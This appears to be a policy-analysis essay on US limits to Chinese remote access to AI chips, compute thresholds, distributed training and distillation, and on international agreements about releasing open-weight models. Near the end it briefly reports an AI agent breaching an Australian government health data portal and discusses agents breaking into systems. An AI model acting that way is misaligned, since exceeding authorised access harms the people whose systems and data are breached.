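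The rule has two obvious gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. ChinaTalk points out that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate anything new, but chips that rank videos could also train a language model, so an inspector would have to determine which they were being used for.

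The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress has not passed that act. BIS now argues that one of its 2023 rules already covered data centres mainly used by a restricted company. But the government has a stronger case than it did when it restricted Fable, because the November rule applies to exported physical chips.

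### What 758 chips can do

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 758 chips provide about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. The time needed for 10^25 FLOP is then

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds

or just over a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers might halve these times, but few developers would start a run that lasts five years.

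Running a finished model depends much more on memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on.

| Job | H100s needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
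| Train a model with 10^25 FLOP | 758 | Just over a year |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | 758 | More than ten years |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | About 29,000 | 100 days |
| Run a model with a trillion weights | 16 | No minimum |
| Run Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | 40 | No minimum |
| Run Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | No minimum |

A Chinese hacking group could therefore rent enough chips to run a trillion-weight model and reach only about 2% of the trigger. This would cost $32 an hour, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. The hardware trigger also poorly measures who can run a large model because it is based on speed, not memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but more memory, at 141 gigabytes, so a single server with eight H200s could just hold the trillion-weight model.

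Fine-tuning also falls below the trigger. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 at $10,000. At the same price, that would buy 5,000 chip-hours, enough to run 16 chips for 13 days.

The rule has more effect on use at a very large scale. With 757 H100s, just under the rule's threshold, a customer could run 47 copies of the trillion-weight model. If each copy served 30 agents at once, the 47 copies would support about 1,400 agents, slightly more than the number that used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese company with millions of customers would need far more computing power and could not rent it abroad without a licensed supplier. But a gang based in Spain could rent any amount, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

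Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated purpose, to make it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). Because the rule was written to restrict training, it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to control downloads. But it is not a substitute for deciding carefully which weights to publish.

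### How far the rule could slow Chinese developers

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing. They make up about a third of the computing in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to account for a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. Both figures are estimates, and companies have reasons to hide how much they rent, but by either one, renting provides a substantial part of China's AI computing.

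The leading open-weight developers seem to be among the renters. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars companies from exporting to China. If he is right, these developers must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. The rule may give Washington some power over how soon Moonshot can train a successor to Kimi K3.

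In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of rented computing that the rule blocks sets back the growth of China's advanced computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to block roughly half of the rented computing to cause the six-month delay in the piece's title. ChinaTalk cautions that the delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter than the delay in computing.

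A single training run also uses only a small part of the total. The largest Chinese model released by October took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On the assumptions above, about 6,500 H100s, or around 0.5% of the rented pool, could do that in 90 days. Developers use much more computing for experiments and for serving customers, so losing rented chips would still hurt them. But a company willing to give up some of that work could probably find enough chips for one dangerous model. The rule is therefore much better at slowing an industry than at preventing a particular model.

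Smuggling reduces the effect further. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is suspected of diverting some to China. A chip licence shows a chip's intended destination, but without later inspections nobody knows whether the chip is still there. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after export.

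Much depends on whether officials enforce the rule. The government can be strict. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. But the administration also wants good relations with Beijing, which says the rule breaks an understanding between the two presidents and has threatened countermeasures. The president could trade the rule away in a dispute about minerals or aircraft, regardless of its value for AI safety.

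### Training in many places at once

Thresholds work best when a large training run needs one large cluster. In ordinary training, each chip works on different text, and the chips combine their corrections after every step. They exchange so much data that engineers normally connect them with very fast cables in one building. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges rare:

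1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from θ and sends the difference.
4. A coordinator averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared weights.
5. Every site receives the new weights and starts another round.

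In simplified form, the update is

new θ = θ + η · average of (θᵢ − θ)

where θᵢ is the version that site i produced and η controls how far the shared weights move. The full method also carries over part of the previous rounds' movement.

Suppose the model has ten billion weights and an update takes two bytes per weight, for a total of 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle about 94% of the time. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, the chips are idle only about 3% of the time. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, but experiments suggest that this does little harm.

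In April 2026, Google published a more robust version that lets sites work at their own pace, so one broken data centre doesn't stop the others (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). The researchers used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of two to five gigabits a second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this took 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous distributed training, and the model did as well on standard language tests as one trained in a single data centre. The sites can also use different generations of chips, which would suit a developer that has to use whatever chips it can get.

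Looser groups have also trained models on widely separated computers over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on computers in three continents. The training used a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 came Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, which was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by a network that outsiders could join and leave. That took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

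Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the largest in data centres, but were growing about 20-fold a year, while those of the leading developers were growing about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five years. This seems unlikely, because they would have to grow more than three-million-fold, and volunteers don't own that many chips. Companies with their own sites and dedicated cables have much better prospects of spreading out large runs. Epoch considered it feasible to spread a ten-gigawatt training run, far larger than any so far, across about two dozen sites.

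The November rule's immediate problem lies between these cases. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres, none of which has other restricted customers. Every site stays below the trigger, but together the 7,000 chips could complete 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks if the distance between them did not reduce efficiency. A regulator could argue that the training run itself makes the data centres "linked" because they share one job. But each operator would see only a customer sending out a file every hour or two. To detect the run, someone would have to add up the customer's rentals across all ten companies.

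Even when spread across separate sites, chips are easier to control than files, because somebody has to supply all 7,000 of them and each site has an owner, an address and an electricity bill. But spreading them out does mean that checks on individual buildings are not enough, and that identifying customers matters more than measuring clusters.

### Cheaper training, copied skills and Chinese chips

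A fixed threshold weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-modelling performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A government could keep lowering its thresholds, but they would gradually cover universities and ordinary businesses, and checking them all would cost more and protect less. Chip controls are therefore most useful for a limited time after a dangerous ability first appears. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses, as they can with the delay between closed and open models.

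Distillation can get around a threshold with even less computing. Suppose a developer collects a million answers from a leading hosted model, each 2,000 tokens long, and uses them to train a model that applies 50 billion weights to each token. The earlier formula gives 6 × 50 billion × 2 billion, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the 758 chips could do in about half an hour. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and a million answers would not pass on everything the leading model can do. But they may transfer a specific skill that took the original developer a great deal of computing to produce. The hosted model's provider is much better placed to stop this than a chip regulator, because it can see the requests.

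China can also make its own chips, and American licences have little effect on chips that a Chinese company designs, manufactures and uses at home. In May 2025 BIS tried to extend US control by warning companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, Mondaq reported. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese customers.

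For now, counting chips overstates how well domestic ones can replace rented ones, because the rented chips sit in much larger clusters, according to ChinaTalk. The advantage of rented chips may not last, since each new American restriction gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and accept worse chips while the company improves. If China eventually made enough good chips for its own developers, Washington would lose most of its influence over their model training, and control would depend on Beijing.

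Controlling chips is least effective when a model's weights are already public. Even with perfect enforcement, the US government could only delay Moonshot's next model. To stop people from running Kimi K3, it would have to take away chips they already own, which would mean searching offices and universities for a few servers at a time, or for laptops in the case of smaller models.

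## Could states agree on who may release what?

States could agree, but by early December 2026 no government had publicly promised another that it would stop its developers from publishing a dangerous model. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. A promise to prevent dangerous releases would be fairly easy to check because everyone can see a public release, but much harder to enforce because nobody can reverse one.

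### When restraint pays

If one country keeps a dangerous model's weights private and another publishes an equally capable model, criminals everywhere can use the published one. The careful country suffers the harm anyway and may lose customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among AI companies, none of which can slow the race alone.

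Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a developer with an equally dangerous model. A country that publishes alone gains 3 points in sales and influence, and the other loses 1. If both publish, neither gains an advantage. Any release also harms both countries, but a second release of a similar model adds no further harm. The table shows A's result first, then B's. (The points are invented.)

| | If a release costs each country 2 | If a release costs each country 5 |
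|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A publishes | +1, −3 | −2, −6 |
| Only B publishes | −3, +1 | −6, −2 |
| Both publish | −2, −2 | −5, −5 |

When the harm is 2, A does better by publishing, whether or not B does. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B withholds, and −2 instead of −3 if B publishes. B faces the same choice, so both publish and end up worse off than if both had withheld.

When the harm is 5, A loses by publishing first, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other. But if A expects B to publish, A does slightly better by publishing too, so fear alone could break the agreement.

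Restraint is stable when a country's own harm from a release is greater than its gain from publishing alone. The harm may differ between the two countries, and a government that expects hackers to attack mainly its rivals will estimate low losses for itself. If a release harms A by 5 points and B by only 2, B will publish because its gain exceeds its harm by 1 point. To prevent that, the agreement would need a penalty of more than 1 point for B, or evidence that convinces B it would suffer more than it thinks.

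Countries also face this choice again with each generation of models. At the lower level of harm, B gains 1 point by breaking the agreement but loses 2 points in every later generation if both countries then publish everything. The prospect of those losses could be enough to make B comply. But it is a poor way to prevent the release of a model that could help start a pandemic, because the first breach may do the damage. Restraint is even more fragile with more countries, because the most optimistic one can release a model that all the others would withhold, as in the unilateralist's curse among developers.

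### Four proposals

Governments could agree on thresholds of danger above which models should not be openly released. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. In September 2025, scientists and former political leaders asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet done so, and less than four weeks remain.

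A threshold might forbid publishing any model that, without its safeguards, could seriously help someone create a pandemic virus. Someone would have to test for this before publication. A government that tests only its own companies' models will be tempted to pass them. Foreign testers would be more independent, but they would need either the weights or permission to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Few developers would hand unreleased weights to a rival state, so supervised testing on their own servers seems more realistic. After publication, any country could download the model and repeat the test. That would be too late to stop the release, but exposing a dishonest result could make other states less willing to trust the next one.

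In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the US and China can compete and still share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They propose a non-proliferation policy in which governments track advanced chips and protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similar aim in May 2026, when he said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Taken literally, that aim would rule out publishing the models' weights, but neither government has said so publicly.

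Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rivals to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter each other from racing for dominance. Sabotage might delay a training run, but a rival would have to act before the model's release, when it might not know whether the developer planned to publish it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further. They fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and have drafted an agreement to halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train the largest Chinese model released by October. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and the publication of that research.

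The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. It is the only one of the four proposals that would clearly restrict the use of weights that are already public. Kimi K3 needs about 40 H100s, so people could run it only under monitoring. A trillion-weight model would barely fit on 16 H100s and smaller models would fit easily, so people could still run these without monitoring.

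The draft's main weakness is political. It asks the two leading countries to give up gains they are competing for, and many officials doubt the danger it is meant to prevent. President Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from late July 2026, asks for much less. Its 1,224 signatories, who work at leading AI companies, warn that automated AI research could make progress too fast to control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace this work, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By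 a rough count on 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. This wording probably helped the letter attract signatures, but it leaves the hardest questions open. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter understates the danger and doubts that better security and oversight could contain self-improving AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks a US-China agreement would be enough to begin with.

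The letter is also about the pace of development, not publication. If the leading closed developers slowed down and the open ones did not, open models would follow closed ones sooner, and defenders would have less time to prepare.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would check | What happens to a country outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thresholds | Publishing models that fail agreed danger tests | National AI institutes, before release; anyone, afterwards | Nothing automatic, so its developers could still publish |
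| Non-proliferation between rivals | Access to dangerous weights and advanced chips | Each state, through chip tracking and its own intelligence | It may lose access to chips, and risks sabotage if it races ahead |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | The coalition, by tracking chips and checking their use | It loses access to chips, and members may act to stop its projects |
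| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | The letter names nobody | The letter has no rule |

Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for an international AI watchdog. A watchdog could help with any of these proposals, but governments would first have to decide what it should look for.

### What the nuclear comparison gets right

People who want an AI treaty often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. So rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, and an agreement can be useful without including everyone.

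The comparison works best for training. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material at declared sites and check whether any is missing. Training a leading model also depends on something scarce, advanced chips, which inspectors could count.

The nuclear treaty's approach works much less well for model weights. Stealing 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, leaves the store short by that amount, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place and an inspector's inventory unchanged. A single country outside an AI agreement could also supply everyone with a model by uploading it, whereas a country outside the nuclear treaty can't supply the whole world with bombs.

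Civilian use also makes AI harder to control than nuclear material. Most reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can look for the additional enrichment. An open-weight model that helps a hospital can also help a hacker with little or no further work. Far more businesses want capable AI models than want enriched uranium, so a broad ban would face much more opposition.

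The nuclear treaty offered benefits to countries that gave up weapons, including access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some still worried that a supplier could cut off their reactor fuel for political reasons, so the IAEA now keeps a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. An AI agreement might similarly offer a model hosted by an international body, so that no single government could shut it off. Countries would get a dependable service without the weights being published, but the body would still need to get chips and a good model from somewhere.

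### Countries that depend on foreign models

French President Macron raised this fear at the G7 summit in June 2026, over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government had just caused Anthropic to take Fable offline worldwide. Macron warned that if the US could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that rely on American AI and the American companies that sell it, National Law Review reports.

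Most countries have few alternatives to American and Chinese models. The United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review. It also cites a Stanford count of notable models released in 2025, in which American organisations had 59, Chinese organisations had 35, and no other country had more than eight.

Even national projects often start with an American or Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION also moved to a Qwen base. Nobody abroad can switch these models off, but their owners still need foreign chips and depend on Alibaba or another developer for the next version.

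Dawn reports that interest in open models grew after the US restricted Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The restrictions began only in mid-June, so they can't explain most of that fall. Dawn also mentions the rising cost of closed models.

A country without a frontier developer has good reason to want open weights even if it fears misuse. Once someone abroad has published a model, local criminals can download it, so telling local hospitals not to use it would give up the benefits without removing the danger. Before publication, however, countries with weak health systems and old computers would gain from a narrow agreement to withhold models that help people make viruses or attack hospitals, because such models could harm them badly. A broad agreement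 between Washington and Beijing to keep all leading models closed would leave these countries dependent on models that the two governments could cut off.

This question has begun to get attention of its own. In October 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), which examines what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. The paper begins with a July event on digital technology and AI held by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, whose 21 members include the US, China and many economies that use both countries' models.

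APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen in November. *APEC Summit* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that they adopted documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, and that Xi called for closer cooperation on AI. It mentions no agreement on who may release models.

### What governments have agreed so far

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The statements commit both sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not to restricting any release. Another exchange is due in November.

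In a speech before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Using similar tests could help them agree on thresholds later, because results from different tests are hard to compare. But sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results, and neither would oblige a government to stop a dangerous model.

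Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says they announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue.

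The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The US, China and Russia did issue a written declaration on nuclear risks at the same summit.

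Wider cooperation is also mostly about information. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and an annual dialogue for governments to discuss it. A network of government AI institutes runs joint tests of models. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries more than limiting what developers publish.

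| Step | Basis | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Matching statements from both governments | Exchanges of views |
| US–China incident channel | Matching statements from both governments | A working channel, though the governments have published no rule on when to use it |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent's account of the talks | Nothing in writing |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Nothing specific so far |
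| UN panel and dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Scientific reports and meetings, but no limits on models |
| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | No binding duty to stop a release |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal | Nothing for countries that don't join |

Further progress will be difficult while each government treats the other's AI industry as a threat. The US tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said after the meeting that America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be about as much as the relationship can currently support.

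The United States and China still have some common interest. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either. China's proposed ban on exporting some AI hacking technology supports his view. The two governments might therefore restrict similar models under their own laws without signing a treaty. But either could later loosen its rules, and other countries would have no say.

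The incident channel is the most practical step so far, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The US has begun telling developers to do so. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests including cases in which an agent breaks into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

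A channel between the US and China also leaves out most of the countries an agent can reach. VOA notes that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Nothing the US and China have announced would require either of them to warn Australia about another such breach.
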